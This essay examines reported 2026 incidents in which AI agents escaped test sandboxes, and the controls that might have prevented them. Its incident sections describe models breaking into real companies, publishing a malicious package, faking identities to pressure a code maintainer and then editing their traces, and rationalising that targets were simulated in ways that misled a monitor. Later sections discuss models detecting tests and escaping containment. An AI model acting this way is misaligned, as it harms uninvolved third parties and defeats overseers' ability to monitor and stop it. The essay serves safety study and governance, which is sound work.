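Most of what is known about the human decisions comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company and concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned reforms and the earlier incidents during training. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The outside investigators learned a lot about why the agents acted as they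 did, but much less about why people let the test continue.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for security risks. The model had to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told in Anthropic's prompt that there was no internet access, but a connection was open and neither company knew. Anthropic attributes the false statement to a misunderstanding between them. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

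OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found six runs that led to unauthorized access at three organizations. It managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the access.

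Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, but found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke into the company's systems, where it obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It recognized that the company was real but carried on, and in two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
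- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Over about an hour, 15 real systems installed and ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

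The research model was the newest of the three, so Anthropic thought the pattern might mean that more advanced models behave better, though it warned against drawing strong conclusions from three cases. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, gives less reason for optimism. When researchers restarted the research model from various points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 kept going when researchers gave it clearer evidence that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

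Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. This result supports listing the permitted targets in every prompt, although a model like Mythos 5 may produce a justification for ignoring the list.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases as serious. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

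### A mistake that one check could have caught

As in OpenAI's case, restricting who could use the models would have made no difference, because everyone involved was authorized. Requiring someone to test the connection from inside the sandbox, and giving them the power to cancel the runs, would very probably have prevented the incidents. Anthropic accepts that checking every possible route beforehand would have helped.

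Testers need time set aside for such a check. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on a new model. A tester on a deadline has a reason to assume that the other company has checked the network. In this case, both companies seem to have made wrong assumptions about the setup.

Live monitoring could have shortened the incidents, because each affected run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, enough time for a responder to step in. But signs of hacking are hard to interpret during a hacking test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing monitoring tools flag most of what models legitimately do in these exercises. A monitor needs a list of the machines the model may attack, so whoever sets up the test has to write one.

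A monitor also needs to be partly independent of the model's account of events. Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, and one type, which reviews a model's written reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor, much as a summary can mislead a second human approver. Anthropic's new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, though the company already knew what to look for.

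### How far do the Meta and Google cases share a cause?

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Irregular, which doesn't name its customers, wrote in August that all the incidents publicly disclosed after Anthropic's had the same cause. It traced the problem to a single test scenario used with several customers. Its engineers had given a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain, their background check had missed the match, and the environment had internet access. Some models then attacked the real domain.

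This explains the Opus 4.7 incident well, but not all of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic says its three July incidents used three different fictional scenarios, and a duplicated name has nothing to do with publishing a malicious package. The broader shared cause was an open internet connection in a test that was supposed to be sealed. Irregular published its explanation before Google disclosed its case in September, so the explanation may not cover that case.

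A mistake by one contractor can reach several laboratories at once. A laboratory that tightens the rules for its own staff still won't find the mistake unless it has the right to inspect the contractor's configuration. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual protections against hacking.

Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports that Irregular argues against sealing every test because testers need internet access to measure a model's hacking ability fully. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. If a test needs a connection, its designers should choose the permitted destinations and monitor them from the start.

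### UK AISI opens the connection on purpose

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated company networks. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents did not break out of their sandbox or attack the institute's other systems.

In 10 of the runs, however, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

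People outside the institute stopped the worst of this. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it was harmful opened it in an isolated environment designed for such material. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. This is much closer to how a stop should work than OpenAI's response in June. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and the monitoring that caught it wasn't designed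 to watch the test. Monitoring built for that purpose could have shortened the incident by days.

### People who never agreed to take part

The maintainer and the other people the agents approached had not agreed to be part of an experiment. Willison describes the institute as having "accidentally attacked other companies". Although the attack was an accident, the institute had chosen to leave the connection open. It notified GitHub and other affected parties only after the event.

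Researchers can't ask everyone on the internet for permission, so if they can't confine an agent to people and systems that have agreed to take part, they should keep it off the open internet. The institute describes its configuration as common practice, and it could add that it opened the connection for downloads and didn't expect agents to target real people. These points reasonably answer an accusation of recklessness, but not the objection about consent. A list of approved download sites would have met much of the stated need, and paid volunteers could play the maintainers in tests of deception.

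A stricter configuration rule probably would have prevented most of the 19 actions. UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it admits that it didn't reconsider the risk of open access quickly enough as models improved. It now intends to require a justification each time it grants internet access. Stricter vetting of operators would again have made no difference, because the developers already trusted UK AISI as a testing partner, which is why it had permission to switch off the filters.

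Approval for such a setting could expire whenever a new model arrives. The approver should also consider permissions together. Internet access might be acceptable for a model with its filters on, and switching the filters off might be acceptable in a sealed sandbox, but approving each request separately could still produce a model with internet access and no filters. In October, UK AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

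### The rights to configure, verify and halt

The table compares what stricter rules would probably have achieved in each case. These are judgements, since nobody can rerun the incidents under different rules.

| Failure | Fewer people allowed to use the model | Stricter rules on configuring and verifying the test | Stricter rules on halting and restarting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No difference | Might have delayed it, but the models exploited unknown flaws | Could have prevented it, if a restart had required a sealed environment |
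| Anthropic and Irregular | No difference | Very probably would have prevented it | Could have shortened it, with live monitoring |
| UK AISI | No difference | Probably would have prevented most of it | Little difference after the alert; earlier detection would have shortened it |

A researcher who is allowed to run a test shouldn't automatically be allowed to decide what it can connect to or whether it is safe to continue. In the mock-company test, the researcher could choose the task and start the run, while an engineer set the network rules and a colleague who hadn't written those rules checked them from inside the sandbox.

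Stopping a run should require fewer approvals than restarting it. Stopping a harmless run wastes some computing time and may delay a deadline, whereas failing to stop a harmful one can lead to a break-in at another company. A laboratory could let anyone on duty stop a run but require two people to approve a restart, at least one of whom isn't waiting for the results. It would have to accept some unnecessary stops, because on-call staff who expect criticism for every false alarm will soon start letting tests continue.

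Laboratories also need the means to stop a test, not just the right to do so. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. Stopping a test fully therefore requires an up-to-date list of every running copy. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, so laboratories should also test their shutdown tools regularly.

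Agents may also need a permitted way to stop. The January incident followed a model's failed attempt to abort its task. In OpenAI's case, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could report a task as impossible and have a person check the claim would have less reason to look for a way out of the sandbox. Some agents would presumably use this option to avoid hard tasks, so testers would have to check a sample of the reports.

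Focusing on these rights also makes it easier to say who was responsible. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to describing the Hugging Face attack as the work of rogue agents. They argue that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour and neglect the environment's design and management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it. This criticism is fair for the decisions of June and July. But the models' behaviour also matters, because different models acted very differently in the same environment.

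### Why these counts don't give a failure rate

The incidents are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate for sandboxes. The reported figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things. UK AISI reported 10 runs in 122, or about 8%. Anthropic's first review reported 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular reported fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

For a simple incident, the chance that a run causes harm outside the sandbox is:

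chance that a route out is open × chance that the model misuses an open route

UK AISI itself opened a route out of the sandbox, so the probability that a route existed was 1. Its 8% figure reflects only the probability that an agent used an available route and does not measure how often a sealed sandbox fails. Anthropic's figure combines the two probabilities, because the 141,006 runs were those in which Claude *could* have had internet access. OpenAI's agents created the route themselves, which further complicates the distinction between the two probabilities.

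The 8% misuse rate depends on which models were tested. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models.

The runs also influenced one another. One of UK AISI's agents left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the 10 runs were not independent. OpenAI's 700 attackers were even less independent because agents recruited each other through the message board, so they are better understood as one large failure.

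The measured incident rate depends on where investigators look. Anthropic eventually found seven affected runs. Dividing these by the 481 million transcripts in its wider search gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million, although almost the same incidents also produced the rate of 1 in 23,500. The rate also depends on whether incidents are detected, as the fourth case shows, and whether organizations disclose them. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern.

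All the tests were also unusual because the models were trying to hack something with reduced safeguards, and some had tasks they couldn't complete. A sandboxed model that summarizes documents would probably behave very differently. To estimate a failure rate for sandboxes, researchers would have to count separate configurations as well as runs, because one wrong network setting can leave thousands of runs uncontained.

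## Why study dangerous systems at all, and why under monitored access?

The testers in the 2026 incidents wanted to find out how dangerous their models were, and in the process the models attacked people and companies who had nothing to do with the tests. It is fair to ask whether anyone should run such tests. The case for running them goes like this:

1. People need to know a system's dangers before they use it, because afterwards the harm may already have happened.
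2. Some dangers appear only when testers run the system with its safeguards reduced.
3. A system with reduced safeguards is more likely to do harm during the test.
4. Only a few people should therefore run such tests, in a sandbox and under observation.

Reducing the safeguards is the hardest step to accept, but a reduced-safeguard evaluation is how testers measure the most a model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers give a model 100 hacking tasks. With its refusals on, it refuses 95 and completes 3 of the other 5, but with its refusals off, it completes 60. The first result shows roughly what an ordinary customer could get from the model, and the second shows roughly what a thief with the weights could get. A company that knew only the first result would badly underestimate the capabilities it was guarding.

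Testing a dangerous model is worth the risk only if the result could change what somebody does. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of revealing a danger that the company then fixes, which avoids 1,000 units of harm, and a 1% chance of causing 500 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 50 units and its expected harm is 5. But if the company would release the model whatever the result, the test has no expected benefit and the same expected harm. Confining the model and limiting access to a few people can reduce the 1% chance of causing harm.

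### Tests that may not be safe

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues pointed out that testing is the main way to learn whether a system is dangerous, but that a test of whether the system is safe to test may itself be unsafe. If testers put a model in a sandbox to see whether it can escape, they may find out only after it has escaped.

Even a test that seems harmless can have this problem. Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable AI that plays *Super Mario Brothers* and cares only about its score. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the highest number it can store. The AI might find the same bugs, then look for flaws in the software that runs the game, because a higher score might be possible outside it. It could end up running code on a real server even though its goal never looked dangerous. Babcock and colleagues also thought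 that the first system with human-level general intelligence might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, so its developers might not have taken suitable precautions.

A laboratory can reduce this circularity but not eliminate it. The paper suggests putting a human security researcher in the AI's position to see what they can do, which tests the container without the dangerous system inside. A model may still find a flaw the researcher missed. The paper also says that a container should be able to hold a system significantly more intelligent than its developers expect. In practice, this means starting with the strictest settings and relaxing them as results come in, instead of tightening them after something goes wrong.

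### Can confinement hold a much more capable system?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that, over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that would also set them free. At that ratio, a one-hour test would give the system more than a century to plan. Vinge considered this the weak form of superhuman intelligence, since the system merely thinks faster. Yudkowsky's role-plays suggest that some gatekeepers give in even to a human who thinks at normal speed.

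In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues see containment as a tool for testing and developing systems with more lasting safety properties, not as a long-term solution. One such property is value learning, in which a system learns what people value and acts on it. Another is corrigibility, in which a system helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. A system with both wouldn't need a container, but developers are very unlikely to get them right on the first try, so they need a container for their early attempts.

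This reply is convincing for systems whose abilities are close to those of the people testing them. Vinge was arguing against the idea that people could confine a superhuman system and safely use its results, which would require them to keep taking its advice. A test only requires the sandbox to hold for a few days, and nobody has to follow the system's advice.

This reply is much less convincing for a system that is already far more capable when testers first switch it on. In every major sandboxing product that Babcock and colleagues looked at, a critical flaw had been discovered within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think that any of the products could withstand a smarter-than-human system. The reply therefore depends on progress being gradual enough for tests of one system to help testers prepare for the next. It also assumes that the temporary period will end. If nobody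 achieves value learning or corrigibility, laboratories will be testing increasingly capable systems in containers that nobody expects to hold forever, and at some point they should stop testing.

### Does controlled study give false confidence?

Even if the sandbox contains the system, a reassuring test result may be wrong. Babcock and colleagues expect a system that knows it is being tested to want to pass, even when it lacks the property being tested for. Evidence that AI systems can recognize tests makes this more than a theoretical concern.

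Even honest test results can mislead. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 300 test runs. If its true rate of harmful behaviour were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But a model with a rate of 0.5% would produce the same result more than a fifth of the time, and it would behave harmfully about 5,000 times in a million uses. Even the conclusion that the rate is below 1% requires the test runs to resemble real use.

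A test that finds a danger is much more informative than one that finds nothing. If a model breaks into a mock company's network, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have held back, or the testers may have given it poor tools. Finding nothing can justify a small next step, such as a slightly less restricted test, but it can't show that a system is safe for everyone to use.

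The objection is strongest when a company uses clean results to justify a release it would otherwise have delayed, because a misleading test is then worse than no test. If the company would have released the system anyway, an imperfect test still gives it a chance to find a problem.

### What are the alternatives?

The simplest alternative is not to build or run such systems. A model that doesn't exist can't escape or be stolen or misused. This also avoids the circularity completely, which no container does. Vinge argued that bans are useless because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that forbidding such advances only ensures that "someone else will get them first".

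Vinge's argument is too sweeping. Governments do restrict some dangerous research, such as work on pathogens, although the commercial rewards there are presumably smaller. His argument also concerns whole technologies, and a single laboratory can decline to run one experiment without giving anyone much of an advantage. Not building a dangerous system is the better choice where developers can agree on it and check that others comply. But once a model exists, or a competitor is about to build a similar one, refusing to test it mainly leaves people ignorant of what it can do.

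Developers could also do all the testing themselves. Their staff know the model best and already have full access to it, so they wouldn't have to send copies or credentials to another organization. Involving fewer organizations also means fewer misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and Irregular. But OpenAI's failure happened in-house, and the 2026 incidents are too few to show which arrangement is safer.

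The main weakness of developer-only testing is that the testers work for the company that wants to sell the model. They may be honest and still overlook what they would prefer not to find. Outside testers bring different assumptions, and the public has more reason to believe them, provided the testers get enough access to do the work properly.

The opposite approach is to open the system to everyone. Thousands of people would try things that no small team would think of, and outsiders could check the results for themselves. This is probably the best way to find faults in a system that can do little harm, but it would mean discovering a dangerous system's faults through the harm they cause. A developer that publishes the weights also can't take them back when someone finds a serious problem. Opening a system makes more sense after controlled tests have given some idea of the worst it can do.

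### What monitoring is for

Monitored access lets people use a system only if someone records and reviews what they do and can stop them. Monitoring can deter misuse, detect problems, stop them and help people learn from them. These functions have different requirements.

Monitoring deters people only if they know their actions are recorded under their own names and expect consequences. Deterrence is useful for operators but not for the system under test, because if the system knew it was monitored, its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it behaves when unmonitored. A laboratory therefore has reason to tell its staff about the monitoring in general terms and to tell the model as little as possible.

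Detection requires a person or program to check the records and recognize trouble, which is hard when trouble is rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms every day will soon expect each one to be false. A second, more careful check of the flagged runs would help, as would a narrower test with a clear list of what the model may do.

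Stopping a problem requires all of this plus a person with the authority to act, a shutdown tool that works, and enough time to use it. If the model can do damage in five minutes, a reviewer who only reads the log every morning can't stop it.

Learning from records is less urgent, but the records must be complete, unaltered and kept for long enough. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff found a break-in that had happened in January. A laboratory that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the evidence.

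A log that nobody reads serves only this last purpose, and only if someone eventually opens it. It may also deter staff for a while if they assume somebody is reading it, but they will probably find out that nobody is.

### Dangerous pathogens in the United States

Biologists have faced a similar problem for much longer. They study organisms such as those that cause anthrax and plague because the work leads to better tests, vaccines and treatments, even though a mistake or theft could kill people. The Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page lists the failures that led to the US rules. In 1995, police arrested a microbiologist who had lied about why he was buying three vials of plague bacteria. Congress responded with a list of dangerous agents and a system for registering laboratories and controlling transfers. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress also restricted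 who could have access to the agents.

The current rules are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A laboratory's registration lasts up to three years and covers particular agents and activities at one physical location. The laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official who is physically present and able to respond to incidents. Some experiments need separate government approval, including certain ones that would make an agent resistant to drugs. These experiments are the closest equivalent to a reduced-safeguard evaluation, since the researcher would make the material more dangerous in order to study it.

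Each person also needs approval. Under the eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, someone has access if they possess an agent or are *able to gain* possession of it. This definition covers people who could get in as well as those who are supposed to, which answers the question Saltzer and Schroeder asked about O'Hara. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the FBI checks each applicant's records for things like serious criminal convictions. A cleaner without approval needs an approved escort who can stop them from taking anything, unless the laboratory has added locks or moved the agents elsewhere.

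A records check can't detect later changes in a person's intentions, so laboratories that handle the most dangerous biological agents must keep assessing their staff, partly by having them report concerns about themselves and each other.

The rules for these agents also require that the people monitoring the alarms can interpret them, and that either guards or police arrive within 15 minutes or the barriers are strong enough to delay an intruder until they do. By the same reasoning, an AI sandbox must hold for longer than its operators take to respond. OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour between a serious alert and a pause, so either the remaining layers of the sandbox must contain the AI agent for that hour or an automatic mechanism must stop it sooner.

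Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program may arrive without warning and copy any records about the regulated work. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when it had 230 registered organizations. Its final reports took an average of 19 business days in 2025, but it passes on serious findings immediately.

The programme reports no confirmed thefts from registered laboratories since 2003, and no deaths among laboratory workers. These are its own figures, and nobody knows how many thefts there would have been under weaker rules. In 2024, it had 8,902 active assessments of individuals and denied access to 18 people. Laboratories filed 273 reports of releases that year, a category that includes accidents such as needlesticks. None of the releases caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. Carefully vetted people still have accidents regularly, so physical containment is also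 necessary, and the reports show where it is weak.

A 2010 executive order, reprinted by CustomsMobile, acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of complying with the controls could discourage legitimate research. It directed regulators to designate a top tier of the riskiest biological agents, which they did in 2012, and the strictest rules now apply only to that tier.

### The Five Safes

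Researchers who use confidential data, such as tax or health records, work under different rules. Ritchie's *The 'Five Safes'* describes a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in 2003 and that many other governments and archives now use. The framework divides an access decision into five questions, which can be adapted fairly easily to the mock-company test.

| Part | Question about data | Equivalent for the mock-company test |
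|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use? | Does the purpose require a model with its refusals off? |
| Safe people | Can these researchers be trusted with it? | Who will run the test, and what training have they had? |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorized use? | Is the network sealed, and is someone monitoring the run? |
| Safe data | Could the data itself identify someone? | How capable is this version, and which safeguards remain? |
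| Safe outputs | Could the published results identify someone? | Could the model's report or scripts do harm elsewhere? |

Each part of the framework can be more or less safe, and a strong control in one part can make up for a weak one in another. A statistics office can let anyone download a file if it first removes enough detail. It can also let researchers see much more sensitive records if they have training, work in a secure facility and submit their results for checking. *Using the Five Safes*, a guide to the framework, stresses that the combination of controls is what matters. Similarly, a laboratory could let many researchers use a model with its refusals on, but let only a few use it with its refusals off, in a sealed sandbox.

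In *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, Ritchie and Tava suggest considering a project's purpose first. Researchers should get the data if the expected benefit to society outweighs the possible loss of privacy, though they admit that much of this is impossible to measure. The same order would suit AI testing, because an approver who starts with the sandbox may spend a week securing a test before anyone asks whether its result would change a decision.

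Ritchie also favours making data available by default, with confidentiality as a constraint on access. He argues that officials have often focused on hypothetical worst cases and ignored extensive evidence about what researchers actually do. AI laboratories have no comparable body of evidence on dangerous models. The little they have from 2026 isn't reassuring, so they have less reason to be open by default, at least until they have a longer record of tests that went well.

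### Where the comparisons fail

A laboratory testing a new AI model has to choose its precautions before it knows how strict they need to be, because the test is meant to find out how dangerous the model is. By contrast, regulators already know that a pathogen is dangerous when they put it on a control list, and a statistics office knows what is in its records.

Location also matters much less for a model. The pathogen rules can tie a registration to a building because a researcher has to be near the organism to work with it. An operator can use a model from another country, and a thief can copy its weights without leaving anything missing from an inventory. The difference is partly one of degree, since someone who steals a few bacteria can grow more, but they still have to carry the sample out and know how to keep it alive. Confidential data is a better comparison here because people can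 also copy it and use it remotely.

The most important difference is that an AI model, unlike a pathogen or a dataset, may be able to persuade its handlers to loosen its containment or mislead them about its own behaviour. The escort rule assumes that only the visitor needs watching, but the escort might need watching too if the model is persuasive.

This also weakens the Five Safes, which let an organization assess each part more or less separately before considering them together. When judging one part, Ritchie assumes that suitable controls will be available for the others. A dataset stays the same whoever uses it and doesn't affect its surroundings, but a capable model might change the network settings, influence the people and hide something in the output. A weakness in one part can therefore undo the others. A laboratory that relies on a strong sandbox to make up for inexperienced operators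 should ask whether the model could use those operators to escape.

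## What does research lose when access is restricted, and how can the loss be reduced?

Controls on a dangerous model also hinder people with good reasons to study it. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues graded containment measures by how much they burden researchers. A light measure is about as much of a burden as adopting a new software library. A medium one noticeably slows the system or makes it harder to develop, and a heavy one severely reduces its performance or usefulness. In the 2017 guidelines, a network firewall counts as light and specialized hardware as medium. Putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible counts as heavy, since a broken part could stop work for days.

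In their guidelines, Babcock and colleagues predict that researchers aiming for a breakthrough short of human-level AI will accept only light measures. They also warn that a burdensome control can make a system less safe, because a researcher may put up with it for a while and then break something critical to security to get around it. They expect this mainly when a container doesn't work with researchers' usual tools or is too tedious to configure.

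Some events since then fit a milder version of the prediction, in which organizations relax the controls themselves and no researcher has to do it in secret. UK AISI opened its sandbox to the internet for downloads, and Anthropic moved part of Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine to keep the product usable.

A measure's grade can also change. The guidelines give a medium grade to a container that uses little computing power but doesn't work with popular tools, until somebody fixes the compatibility. An engineer may therefore improve containment more by spending a month making a sandbox convenient than by spending that month adding another restriction.

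### What outside evaluators need

Employees who find a restriction unworkable can ask a colleague to change it, but outside evaluators have to work with whatever access the company gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

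Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send the model prompts and read its output. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and may let them train it further on their own data. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs.

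An evaluator with only black-box access can test a model's outputs but can't rule out hidden behaviour, because nobody can try every input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes this case. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a particular sequence of five words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10^20 possible sequences, so an evaluator who tried a million a day would need about 270 billion years to try them all.

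Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box access with an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, while white-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's activations differ between the two groups. If nothing inside the model distinguished them, the auditor would have much better evidence that it didn't pander. But a capable model would probably represent a user's politics internally even if this never affected its answers, so finding a difference would prove little. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect.

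Grey-box access helps most with rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read the probability of that answer after asking once. Reading probabilities works less well for a long series of actions, such as an attack on the mock company, because the model can reach the same result in many ways.

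*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box tests, treating them as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that they show how a system would behave, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Black-box access can also include a model with its refusals turned off, which is enough to run the mock-company test. Testers need deeper access mainly to find out why a model failed.

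### Information and time

Evaluators who lack information about a model can't always tell whether it has worked something out or remembered it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, recall that GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing pictures from code. The drawing is less impressive if the training data included similar ones, and people had posted many TikZ animals online. An evaluator who can't search the training data can't tell whether it did. The same problem arises with hacking tasks that have published solutions.

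Evaluators also need to know which version of the model they tested. Otherwise, a company could pass the evaluation with one version and sell another. This information is easy to provide, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about how the model works.

An evaluator without enough time may be unable to tell whether a failure was due to the model. When a model fails to break into the mock company, a machine may have crashed, or the model may have lacked a tool it needed. To rule these out, the evaluator has to repair the test and run it again. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't do this or design new tests, so they mostly find obvious problems. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change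 the model so much that the results no longer apply.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels (AL).

| Level | Model | Information (examples) | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with refusals or filters off | System prompt, list of safeguards, topics left out of the training data | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
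| AL2 | Grey-box | The developer's testing methods in detail | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

Giving evaluators more of one kind of access only partly makes up for restricting another. Evaluators who can see probabilities save time because they need fewer repeats. But a thousand pages of internal reports are of little use to someone with a week to read them, and even complete training records may not reveal a behaviour detectable only inside the model. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could already offer AL2 safely. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a model with private weights.

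### Structured access

A company can let people study a model closely without handing it over. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a middle course between publishing an AI system and keeping it secret. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so the developer can keep the file on its own servers and let others use the model through an interface, under rules that the developer can enforce and change.

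Withholding only part of the information works badly by comparison. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried that it would write offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. People who found a substitute online could use the chatbot without limits, and everyone else couldn't use it at all.

Under structured access, a researcher could write a program that analyses the model's activations, and the developer could run it and send back the results. In a version that Casper and colleagues describe, evaluators first build their tests on a mock model they can inspect freely, then submit them to run on the real one. But some requests reveal more than they seem to. For example, someone who collects enough output probabilities can work out parts of a model's design. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure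 for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

One criticism of structured access is that it gives developers too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argues that publishing a model doesn't really share power, because it lets everyone use the model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. This is a good answer to people who think publication is more democratic, but it doesn't help a researcher whom a company has turned away, unless someone outside the company decides who gets access.

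### Fewer replications and friendlier evaluators

When only invited groups can study a model, other scientists can't easily check their results. For example, other researchers presumably can't use OpenAI's encrypted prototype to test METR's explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. A second group also needs the same version of the model to repeat an experiment, and the company may have replaced or withdrawn it by then. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting access makes it harder for a company to publicize only its best test runs.

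Companies can also choose evaluators who are unlikely to embarrass them. Bucknall and colleagues note that most evaluations depend on voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse them. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's access programmes. Other applicants sometimes received no reply. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, and a company with a backlog may answer people it knows without intending to favour them.

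Evaluators may also lose access to employees willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may miss problems that nobody has written down.

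### Legal risks for uninvited researchers

Anyone can test a released model, but doing so may break the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarized existing work. Researchers also risked lawsuits under US laws on computer access and copyright. Longpre and colleagues say these risks encourage researchers to study less important problems.

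They propose that companies make two promises, which they call safe harbours:

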